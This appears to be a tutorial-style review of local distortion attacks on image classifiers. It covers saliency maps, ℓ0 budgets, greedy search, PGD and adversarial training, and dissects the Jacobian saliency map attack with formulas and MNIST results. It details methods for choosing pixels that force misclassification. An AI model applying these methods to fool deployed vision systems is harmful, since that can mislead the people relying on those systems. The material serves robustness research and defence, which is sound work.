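# Local distortion attacks on image classifiers: choosing influential regions and searching for a small change that causes misclassification

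## Images, classifiers and the search for a small local change

A local distortion attack makes an image classifier give the wrong label by changing a small part of the image, such as a few pixels, a patch or the area around one object. The attacker estimates which parts of the image influence the classifier's decision, distorts some of them, checks the new output and repeats until the label changes or the attack reaches its set limit. A successful attack produces an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it but a person would still label it correctly.

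NIST (2025), the American standards agency, dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004 and those against image-recognising neural networks to 2013. Many of the best-known image attacks change every pixel by an amount too small to see, whereas local attacks change only a small part of the image, often drastically. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) suggests that, outside the laboratory, such a change might look like a few raindrops reflecting the sun on a stop sign.

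### From pixel values to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) represent a grey image of h by w pixels as hw brightness values between 0 and 1, and a colour image as 3hw values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue channel. The network passes these values through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions to produce one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which serve as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest score.

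Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4.0 for cat, 3.2 for dog and 1.0 for lorry. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 67%, 30% and 3%, and the label is "cat". The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit:

m(x) = z_y(x) − max z_j(x), taken over all classes j other than y

Here x is the image, y its true class and z the logits, and the margin is 0.8. The classifier mislabels the image once the margin falls below zero, so most attacks try to lower it.

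The image gradient shows which way to push. Engineers train a network by computing how its error changes with each weight and adjusting the weights accordingly. An attacker, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, explain, uses the same machinery to adjust the input instead. The gradient of the margin with respect to the image has one entry for every pixel value. If an entry is −3, raising that value by 0.1 should lower the margin by about 0.3. For a change r spread over several values the prediction is a sum:

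m(x + r) ≈ m(x) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ

Papernot and colleagues use the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class output with respect to every input value. They illustrate it on a toy network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, where a small change to the second input alone makes the network misclassify an example it had classified correctly.

The approximation holds for small steps, but changing a pixel across its full range is a large step. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows that for such a change, the true change in the margin can differ from the predicted one by at most λC/2, where C is the number of channels in the pixel and λ measures how fast the gradient can vary across the pixel's range. This bound shrinks with the square of the step, so it is about a thousand times smaller when an attack moves a pixel by 8/255 of its range than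 when it turns the pixel from black to white.

### The attacker's goal and the attacker's access

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. To do so, the targeted attack must push the highest other logit minus the target's logit below zero. In the example above, an untargeted attacker only has to close the gap of 0.8 to "dog", while an attacker who wants "lorry" has to close a gap of 3.0. Carlini and Wagner point out that running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result gives an untargeted attack. They also report results for easy, average and hard targets separately, because the choice of target affects how strong an attack looks.

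What the attacker can observe matters as much. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks on this basis, and NIST divides black-box attacks along the same line:

- In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model and can compute its gradients. NIST's definition includes knowledge of the training data, but the attack of Papernot and colleagues needs only the architecture and the weights.
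- In a score-based attack the attacker submits images and reads back the logits or probabilities.
- In a decision-based attack the attacker gets only the final label.

A query is one evaluation of the target model on a candidate image, and attackers without gradients try to use few of them. A score-based attacker can alter one pixel and see whether the true class's score drops. A decision-based attacker sees only the label and learns nothing when it stays the same, so the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the model already mislabels, possibly pure noise. It moves towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that brings the correct label back. A defender can block gradients with non-differentiable components and disturb scores with randomness, but Brendel and colleagues expected attacks that use only the label to withstand both defences better.

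### How large is a change?

Papers on adversarial examples measure the size of a change r in four ways. The ℓ0 size is the number of values changed, the ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of r, and the ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute change to any one value. In a grey image of nine pixels, an attack that alters two values, by 0.5 and 0.1, has smaller ℓ0 and ℓ1 sizes than one that alters all nine by 0.1, but larger ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes.

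| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two values, by 0.5 and 0.1 | 2 | 0.6 | √0.26 ≈ 0.51 | 0.5 |
| All nine values, by 0.1 each | 9 | 0.9 | √0.09 = 0.30 | 0.1 |

The two-value change is smaller by ℓ0 and ℓ1 but larger by ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Whether an attack is small therefore depends on the measure, and a defence built for one measure may give little protection against attacks that are small by another.

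For colour images, most local attacks count changed pixels rather than changed channel values. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, treat a pixel and its three channels as one unit, and Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its channels differs. An attack's pixel budget, k, is the largest number of pixels it may change.

None of these numbers measures what a person notices, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. For example, turning three pixels bright green on a grey road has a tiny ℓ0 size but is easy to spot. *AutoAdversary* (2022) therefore searches for the fewest pixels to change while limiting how much each can change, which combines ℓ0 with ℓ∞.

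A budget also has to be read against the size of the image. Three collections supply most of the test images:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes.
- ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers usually scale to 224 by 224 pixels.

Twenty pixels are about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.04% of an ImageNet one.

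### Projected gradient descent, adversarial training and scores

When the limit is on the largest change, attackers have a standard recipe, projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) )

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the true class less probability, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the image. The step changes every value by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then brings any value that differs from the original by more than the limit back within it. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better.

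The best-known defence, adversarial training, uses the same method to train a model on attacked images with their correct labels. An inner search finds the change that raises the loss most, and an outer search adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, the model of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among the 186 reaches 75.28% accuracy when an attack may change every pixel value by up to 8/255. It labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. These models were trained to resist faint changes spread over the whole image, whereas a local attack changes only part of it.

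Two scores that recur in the results are easy to confuse. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an attack on those 900 makes it misclassify 630, the success rate is 70% and the robust accuracy is 27%. Definitions vary slightly. For example, the "fooling rate" of Modas and colleagues counts every image whose label changes, whether or not the model's original label was correct.

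Attacking a classifier gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines the true figure over all permitted changes. No attack can try them all, so a weak attack makes a model look safer than it is. Evaluators therefore combine attacks. The standard test for few-pixel changes, sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), runs three and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. In the experiments of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, an ordinary ImageNet classifier had a robust accuracy of 2.6% under sAA when up to 50 pixels could be changed.

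### Why counting pixels makes the problem hard

The attacker's problem, in its smallest-change form, is to

minimise ‖r‖₀ subject to m(x + r) < 0 and 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

where ‖r‖₀ is the ℓ0 size. The fixed-budget version sets k in advance and asks for the lowest margin that k pixels can reach.

The range condition matters in practice for local attacks because they change each chosen pixel so much that its new value often falls outside the allowed range. Modas and colleagues tested an attack that approximates the classifier's decision boundary by a flat surface and takes the shortest step across it, measured in ℓ1. On an ImageNet classifier, the attack succeeded almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels. When they clipped the altered pixels to values that an image file can hold, the success rate fell to 13%.

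The deeper difficulty is minimizing the number of changed pixels. Each pixel adds one to the count as soon as its value changes at all, and changing it further adds nothing, so the count has no useful derivative to follow. The attacker also can't average two good solutions to get a better one, because the average of two 20-pixel changes may alter 40 pixels. The attacker therefore has to search over discrete sets of pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has more than 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20.

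Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied networks with inputs of 0 or 1 and asked whether flipping at most k inputs can change the output. They proved that this question is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Anyone can check a proposed set of flips quickly, but unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can find such a set whenever one exists. Finding the smallest change is at least as hard. These results concern the worst case, so a particular image may still be easy.

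For a linear model the same question is easy. Each input contributes a fixed amount, so the attacker ranks the inputs by how much flipping each would help and flips the top k. If those do not change the output, no other k will. In a network the contributions interact. For example, one ReLU unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) acts as an AND gate. Starting from (0, 0), flipping either input alone leaves the output at 0, but flipping both raises it to 1. Any method that scores inputs one at a time therefore gives both a score of zero. Local distortion attacks still rank pixels, so their success depends on how closely the classifier behaves like a linear model around a given image.

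A common alternative to minimising the number of changed values exactly is to minimise the ℓ1 size of the change, which tends to concentrate it in few values. The other is to search greedily and accept a good answer that may not be the best.

### The loop that the attacks share

Underneath their differences, the greedy attacks repeat the same steps:

1. Score the locations, by gradient or by trial.
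2. Choose one or several of them.
3. Distort the image there.
4. Query the model on the result.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise keep the distortion and continue, or undo it and try another.

LocalSearch, an early score-based method, uses a simple loop. According to *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026), the attacker generates several versions of the image with a few pixels altered, keeps the one for which the model gives the original label the lowest probability, and repeats the process from that version until the label changes. GreedyFool (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) alters more and more pixels until the classifier errs, then restores those that did not need to change.

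*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* divides the loop into a proposal, which generates the next candidate image, and an acceptance rule, which determines whether to keep it. The acceptance rule can matter more than the quality of the proposals. In the paper's idealised example, an attack may change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels and needs 10 of the 50 helpful ones to succeed. If the search picks pixels at random and accepts every candidate, it succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. Swapping one pixel at a time, still at random, but keeping only the swaps that lower the margin takes about 300 steps on average.

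Every proposal involves two decisions, where to change the image and what to change there. The second is easier because, once the pixels are chosen, only their continuous values remain to be set, and PGD applies again. For a single pixel, the attacker can often skip the search and set each channel to its maximum if the margin's derivative with respect to that channel is negative, or to zero if it is positive. A colour pixel requires the signs of three derivatives, one per channel. To choose where to change the image, attackers rank all 50,176 pixels of an ImageNet photograph by usefulness, using a saliency map that scores each pixel or region by its estimated influence on the classifier's output.

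## How attackers estimate which parts of an image matter

Most saliency maps that attackers use come from research on explaining classifiers, which aims to show people why an image received its label. A map that explains a label well can still mislead an attacker who is trying to change it. Some maps require access to the network's weights, while others require only the image.

### Maps that need the network's internals

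The gradient map is the simplest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, in which each pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image its gradient plays the part of the weights. For class y with logit z_y, the map's value at pixel p is

M(p) = max over channels c of |∂z_y/∂x(p, c)|

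One backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large absolute value as meaning that the pixel needs the least change to affect the score most. These values can help an attacker choose which pixels to change, but they omit the derivative's sign. The attacker needs the sign to know whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

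Class activation maps score regions instead. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and its last convolutional layer outputs a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, that respond to patterns such as parts of objects. Some networks average each feature map A_k into one number and add up these averages, with weights w_k for class y, to get the logit. The class activation map (CAM) applies the same weights before the averaging:

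CAM(i, j) = Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j)

CAM requires no gradients, but it works only for networks built this way. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction. They replaced w_k with the gradient of the logit, averaged over the Z cells of the feature map:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂z_y/∂A_k(i, j)

Grad-CAM(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

Taking the maximum with zero keeps only the cells that raise the class's score. Without this step, the maps sometimes also highlighted other objects. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the map has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224-pixel image. An attacker can use the map to choose which block to distort, but not which of the block's 256 pixels.

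Integrated gradients address a failure of the plain gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1. Their method adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image x′ to the actual image:

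IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

With a baseline of 0, the input in the example now gets the full credit of 1. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). The usual baseline for photographs is a black image. This can mislead attackers, because a black pixel always scores zero, even if brightening it would change the label.

### Maps from the image alone, and maps from trial

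Salient object detection leaves the classifier out altogether. A separate model D, trained on pictures in which people have marked the main object, takes the image and returns a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

s = D(x)

*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian, 2020) defines an object map of this kind and uses the boxes and outlines that come with some datasets as approximations of it. The attacker needs no access to the target classifier, but the map is the same for every classifier, regardless of what each has learned to rely on.

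Direct probing uses the target's output scores. The attacker distorts one patch P and reads off the drop in the true class's probability:

d(P) = p_y(x) − p_y(x with P distorted)

The technique goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early study of what the layers of these networks respond to, which covered parts of the image and recorded the effect on the output. An attacker can probe with the same distortion that the attack will use, as the patch-by-patch system RLAB does, and so measure the effect of a real attack step directly. This probe still tests each patch in an otherwise intact image, as Sarpong and Commey point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), so it can miss patches that matter only together.

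| Map | What the attacker needs | Cost for one image | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Single pixels |
| CAM | Feature maps and final weights of a suitable network | One forward pass | Coarse regions |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients | One forward and a partial backward pass | Coarse regions |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients and a baseline image | 20 to 300 gradient computations | Single pixels |
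| Salient object detection | The image | No queries to the target | Whole objects |
| Direct probing | Output scores | One query per patch, plus one for the unaltered image | Size of the patch |

Probing a 224-by-224-pixel image in 16-by-16 blocks takes 197 queries, while probing it pixel by pixel takes 50,177. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlights much the same areas as covering patches does, with orders of magnitude less computation, but it requires access to the network's internals. An attacker who sees only labels can use a map computed from the image alone. The attacker can also train a substitute model by querying the target and compute the maps on the substitute, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) mention in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*.

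### Three meanings of "salient"

CAM, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion (covering parts of the image) estimate which regions support the current label. A gradient map shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. Salient object detection predicts which parts of the image will draw a person's attention.

Different ways of judging which region matters can give different answers for the same image. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e^(−5a) to show how a network's response can flatten out. Suppose a classifier's score for "boat" is 1 − e^(−5a) + 0.2b, where a measures the hull and equals 1, and b measures the ripples on the water and equals 0.5. Erasing the hull would lower the score by 0.993 and erasing the ripples would lower it by only 0.1, so the label depends mostly on the hull. But the score's slope is 0.034 for the hull and 0.2 for the ripples,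 so a tiny change to the ripples affects the score about six times as much as the same change to the hull. A person looks at a third region, a bright red buoy that the classifier ignores.

Credit can be split similarly in real photographs. When Sundararajan and colleagues computed integrated gradients for a picture of a cabbage butterfly, pixels on the leaf received credit along with the butterfly. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) generated images containing a main subject and a less prominent second object, and much of the attack was concentrated on the second object. In the successful attack images, people still took the original subject to be the main content, while the classifier output the attacker's chosen class.

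An attacker also has to consider differences between logits, because these determine the label, whereas most of these maps explain only one logit. If brightening a pixel raises the logits for "cat" and "dog" equally, the gradient map for "cat" marks the pixel as important even though changing it doesn't affect the gap between the two classes. Mangla and colleagues show that, where a network is locally linear, the shortest change that lets class j overtake the true class y follows the gradient of z_j − z_y, the difference between their logits. To avoid searching for the best j, they use the true class's gradient alone. With changes of up to 8/255 to every pixel value, this shortcut still lowered the accuracy of both ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers.

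*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) makes the same correction for regions. It replaces the logit in Grad-CAM's formula with the true class's logit minus the mean, maximum or smooth maximum of the other logits. With the maximum, the map shows which regions contribute to the margin. For models with many classes, the paper recommends the mean because the maximum makes the maps noisy.

### Why the steepest pixel can be the wrong choice

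Even the exact gradient of the margin can rank the pixels incorrectly, because pixel values have limits. For example, suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 0.9 on an image of four grey pixels, and the attacker may set any pixel to any value from 0 to 1.

| Pixel | Value | Margin gradient | Helpful direction | Room left | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −4 | Up | 0.1 | 0.4 |
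| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | Down | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | Down | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Down | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Pixel 1 has the steepest gradient, but it is already nearly white, so its value can rise by only 0.1. Changing it lowers the margin to 0.5, which doesn't change the label. Pixel 2's gradient is half as steep, but its value has five times as much room to change. Turning it black lowers the margin to −0.1, so changing this pixel alone causes misclassification. The attack can't succeed without pixel 2, because changing the other three pixels together lowers the margin by only 0.8.

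The general score follows from the limits. If an attacker changes a pixel of value x by v, then v must lie between −x and 1 − x. The predicted fall in the margin is −g·v, where g is the margin's gradient at that pixel. This is a straight line in v, so it is largest at one end of the range:

gain = max( −g(1 − x), g·x )

The first term is the gain from turning the pixel white, and the second is the gain from turning it black. Each term multiplies the gradient by how far the pixel's value can still move in that direction. In a colour image, the pixel's gain is the sum of this expression over its three channels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ranks candidate pixels by this sum.

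Ranking pixels by gradient alone is correct when the attack allows only small changes. If each pixel in the example can change by at most 8/255, pixel 1 can lower the margin by 0.125 and pixel 2 by 0.063, so pixel 1, which has the steeper gradient, is the better choice. Pixel 2 becomes the better choice once the limit exceeds 0.2. Simonyan and colleagues' reading of the gradient map therefore works better for attacks that make faint changes across the image than for attacks that repaint a few pixels.

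Another common map multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. This covers only half of the gain formula, the effect of turning the pixel black, whether or not that helps the attacker. For pixel 1 the product is −3.6, the largest in size, but turning that pixel black would raise the margin by 3.6. For a linear classifier, integrated gradients with a black baseline give the same numbers. An attacker who only blacks out pixels can use these numbers if they keep the signs, but one who also brightens pixels needs the full formula.

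In a network the gain is only a prediction, and its error is limited by the bound given earlier for full pixel changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows that the predicted order of two pixels is certain only if their predicted gains differ by more than the sum of their error bounds. A later section covers the empirical evidence on how often the predicted order is correct in real attacks.

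### How a map goes stale

A gradient map describes the classifier at one image, so it can become outdated each time the attack accepts a change. Zhang and colleagues note that the second derivatives of ReLU networks are zero, so the gradient stays constant until some unit switches on or off, and then it jumps. Turning a pixel from black to white can switch many units, while a fainter change may switch few.

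Suppose the margin is

m = 0.5 + 2·max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) − x₃

and all three pixels are black, so that m = 2.5. The gains on the clean image are 2, 2 and 1. An attacker with a budget of two pixels who trusts this ranking turns the first two white. The first change lowers the margin to 0.5 and switches the ReLU unit off. The second then does nothing, because both pixels worked through the same unit. An attacker who recomputes the map after the first change finds that the second pixel's gain has dropped to zero, picks the third pixel instead and reaches −0.5.

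GreedyPixel, an attack that changes pixels one at a time, orders them using the gradient at the clean image and never updates that order. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had 36.8% robust accuracy against GreedyPixel with ten pixels, compared with 0.1% against sparse-AutoAttack. The attacks also differ in other ways, so the fixed order may explain only part of the gap.

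Recomputing the importance map takes one backward pass for a plain gradient, 20 to 300 gradient computations for integrated gradients, and another full round of queries for probing. The Jacobian saliency attack recomputes its scores after every change to the image.

### Tests of whether the maps reflect the classifier

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a saliency map as faithful if it marks all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Nobody has a correct map to compare against, so most tests look for signs of failure.

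The best-known tests come from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the saliency map each time. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. A map that depends on what the classifier has learned should change substantially in both tests.

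Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' test, which randomises a network's layers and checks whether the map changes. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation's maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no classifier, so an attacker who relied on them would be following the outlines in the photograph.

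Integrated gradients maps still showed the shape of a bird after the trained weights in several blocks of the network had been replaced with random ones, and pixel rankings by absolute value stayed similar. The signs, however, became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the lasting shape to the formula, which multiplies the gradient by the input, so the image remains visible even when the gradient is noise. An attacker who drops the signs therefore loses much of the classifier's contribution to the map while keeping much of the photograph.

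Recent repeats of the randomisation test suggest that whether a method passes depends on the setting. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop disease, measured the rank correlation between maps before and after randomisation on 40 images. Grad-CAM's correlation fell to 0.39 when only the final classifier was randomised. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, had changed substantially in the 2018 tests, but here its correlation was 0.75 at the same stage. It was 0.81 when the last feature block was also randomised, and fell to 0.32 or below only after the randomisation reached earlier blocks.

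Whether a map passes a randomisation test also depends on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a map built into the network kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, a clear failure by that measure, but its top tenth of patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, about what chance would give. The overlap is more useful to an attacker, because an attack changes only the highest-ranked patches. Similarly, *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that two probing methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, kept a structural similarity of about 0.86 on two networks although their pixel rankings correlated weakly. Both methods score segments cut from the input image, so the segment outlines stay the same when the weights change.

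The choice of images can also affect whether a method passes the randomisation test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a version that combines several objects in one picture to control where the relevant features lie, and guided backpropagation passes it.

Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. They cite a comparison of six explanation methods in which the median rank correlation between two maps of the same prediction was below 0.5, and when two maps differ this much, at most one can be the best guide for a given attack.

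A second group of tests deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. This is close to what an attacker does, but researchers who study explanations distrust it, since the score may fall only because the network has never seen such an unnatural image. To address this, a test called ROAR deletes the top pixels from the training images, trains a new network on them and compares its loss of accuracy with the loss from random deletions. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that several methods did little better than random rankings. This result is less relevant to attacks, because the attacker faces a fixed network and succeeds even if the score falls only because the image looks unnatural. The simpler deletion test is therefore a better guide for attacks, provided that it uses the same distortion as the attack.

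Researchers have also deliberately changed either a classifier's label or its saliency map with little effect on the other. Zhang and colleagues built adversarial examples that changed the label while the saliency map stayed close to that of the original image. Piland and colleagues instead fine-tuned ImageNet models for one epoch so that Grad-CAM would highlight the border of any image, without the models losing accuracy. An attacker who trusted Grad-CAM on such a model would put all of the distortion on the border.

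## The Jacobian saliency attack

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), one of the first few-pixel attacks. It uses a saliency map to change an image's label, whereas most saliency maps are used to explain one. JSMA is a white-box, targeted attack that uses the network's derivatives to find pixels whose changes will move the image towards a chosen wrong class t.

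### Steps and formulas

The version for handwritten digits works as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels by how much changing both should favour class t over the other classes.
3. Change the two pixels in the best pair by a fixed amount θ.
4. Remove any pixel that has reached 0 or 1 from the search.
5. Stop if the label is now t, if the attack has reached its distortion limit or if no pixels are left. Otherwise return to step 1.

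With θ = 1, each chosen pixel turns white in a single step. JSMA checks whether the label has changed but not whether the last change helped, so it accepts every proposal and never restores a pixel.

The score combines two sums from the Jacobian. For input value i, let

a_i = ∂F_t/∂x_i

b_i = Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i

where F_j is the network's output for class j. The first is the effect of raising the input on the target class, and the second is its total effect on all the other classes. The map for raising pixels is

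S⁺(i) = 0 if a_i < 0 or b_i > 0, and a_i · |b_i| otherwise

An input scores above zero only if raising it helps the target and also lowers the other classes' total. The map for lowering pixels reverses both conditions:

S⁻(i) = 0 if a_i > 0 or b_i < 0, and |a_i| · b_i otherwise

Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels met these strict conditions, so they scored pairs, adding the two pixels' values of a and of b before applying the same test. In their example, the first pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, which strongly favours the target but fails because b is slightly positive. The second has a = −0.5 and b = −6, and fails because a is negative. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which passes with a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. Larger groups would offer more such combinations, but the number to check grows quickly with group size.

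### What the formula hides

The paper writes the score in terms of class probabilities, which always add up to one. Changing a pixel can't alter that total, so the derivatives of all the classes with respect to any pixel add up to zero. It follows that

b_i = −a_i

S⁺(i) = a_i² if a_i > 0, and 0 otherwise

The two conditions are then equivalent, and the other classes add no information to the score. The score of a pair is (a_p + a_q)², so the best pair is the two pixels with the largest target derivatives. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of an open-source library of attacks and defences, uses this identity to avoid searching over pairs.

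With probabilities, neither pixel in the example could exist. A pixel with a = 5 would have b = −5 and would pass on its own with a score of 25, while a pixel with a = −0.5 would have b = 0.5 and would fail. Pairing them would give a score of 4.5² = 20.25, lower than the first pixel's alone.

The case for pairs therefore depends on using logits, which don't have a fixed total. Papernot and colleagues used logits in their experiment because they found that softmax produced extreme derivatives and less accurate maps. Later descriptions often omit this detail. For example, Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, write the score in probabilities but still justify pairs by saying that the sum of the other classes' derivatives often rules out single pixels. With probabilities, that sum can only rule out pixels that the target's own derivative already rules out.

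Using logits creates two problems of its own. First, the sign test can reject very good pixels. If the example comes from a ten-digit classifier, raising the first pixel increases the target's logit at a rate of 5 and the other nine logits at an average rate of only 0.01. This pixel closes the gap to the other classes at an average rate of 4.99, yet it fails the test. The second pixel closes the gap at an average rate of only about 0.17 and mainly helps the first pixel pass.

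The second problem is that the sum gives every other class equal weight. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, describe a change that raises the target's logit from 10 to 20 but also raises another class's logit from −40 to −20. The other class's probability stays practically zero, but JSMA rejects the change because the sum has risen. The derivative of the target's probability avoids this:

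∂F_t/∂x_i = F_t · (∂Z_t/∂x_i − Σ_k F_k ∂Z_k/∂x_i)

Here Z_k is the logit of class k, and the sum covers all classes. Each class is weighted by its probability, so classes with negligible probability contribute almost nothing. The factor F_t is the same for every pixel and doesn't affect the ranking. But if F_t is extremely small, the computer may round every derivative to zero, and the pixels can't be ranked.

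Defensive distillation produces this rounding. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant such as 100, then removes the division, which leaves the logits about 100 times larger. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reports that the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network. Carlini and Wagner restored the division inside the attack and reached a 96.4% success rate on distilled MNIST networks, changing 36.4 pixels on average. They also ranked pixels by a − b instead of the product, and found that choosing one pixel at a time worked as well as choosing pairs. The identity explains why, because it makes a − b equal to 2a, so both rules rank the pixels that pass the sign test by the target's derivative alone.

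### The MNIST experiment

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. Their version had two convolutional layers, each followed by a layer that shrinks the feature maps, then a layer of 500 units and an output layer of ten. It classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly.

JSMA was tested on 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets, with one attack per image for each of the nine other digits, or 270,000 attacks in total. Each step raised two pixels by θ = 1, and an attack could change at most 14.5% of the 784 pixels, which allows 56 steps, or 112 pixels. JSMA reached the chosen class in 97.10% of cases. The successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32, and each took less than a second.

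Targets 0, 8 and 9 were easy to reach, while 1 and 7 were hard. MNIST digits are white on black, so raising pixel values can only add to the strokes, which may explain why a thin digit such as 1 was hard to produce. Lowering pixel values reached the target in only 64.7% of 9,000 attacks. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels leaves the network with less information to classify. The attack also has fewer pixels to darken because most of an MNIST image is already black, which may also contribute to the low success rate.

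They also ran JSMA on a completely black image, and the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 were recognisable as those digits. They took this as evidence that the map finds features relevant to each class. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with an attack that needs fewer pixels, none of the digits was recognisable. The pixels that change a label most efficiently therefore need not look like the new class to a person.

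To test how people saw the altered images, Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

| Images shown | Share that people labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 90% |
| More than 14.29% changed | 71% |

The threshold of 14.29% is 112 pixels, the most that the main experiment could change. Most of the altered images therefore still met the definition of an adversarial example. But the study didn't test whether people noticed the changes, so it doesn't support the paper's further claim that people can't perceive them. In a separate test, pixel changes of up to 0.7 in either direction left people about as accurate as on the originals.

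### The cost of searching pairs

An image with n input values has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and JSMA scores them all again after every change.

| Image | Input values | Pairs per step |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | about 4.7 million |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | about 11.3 billion |

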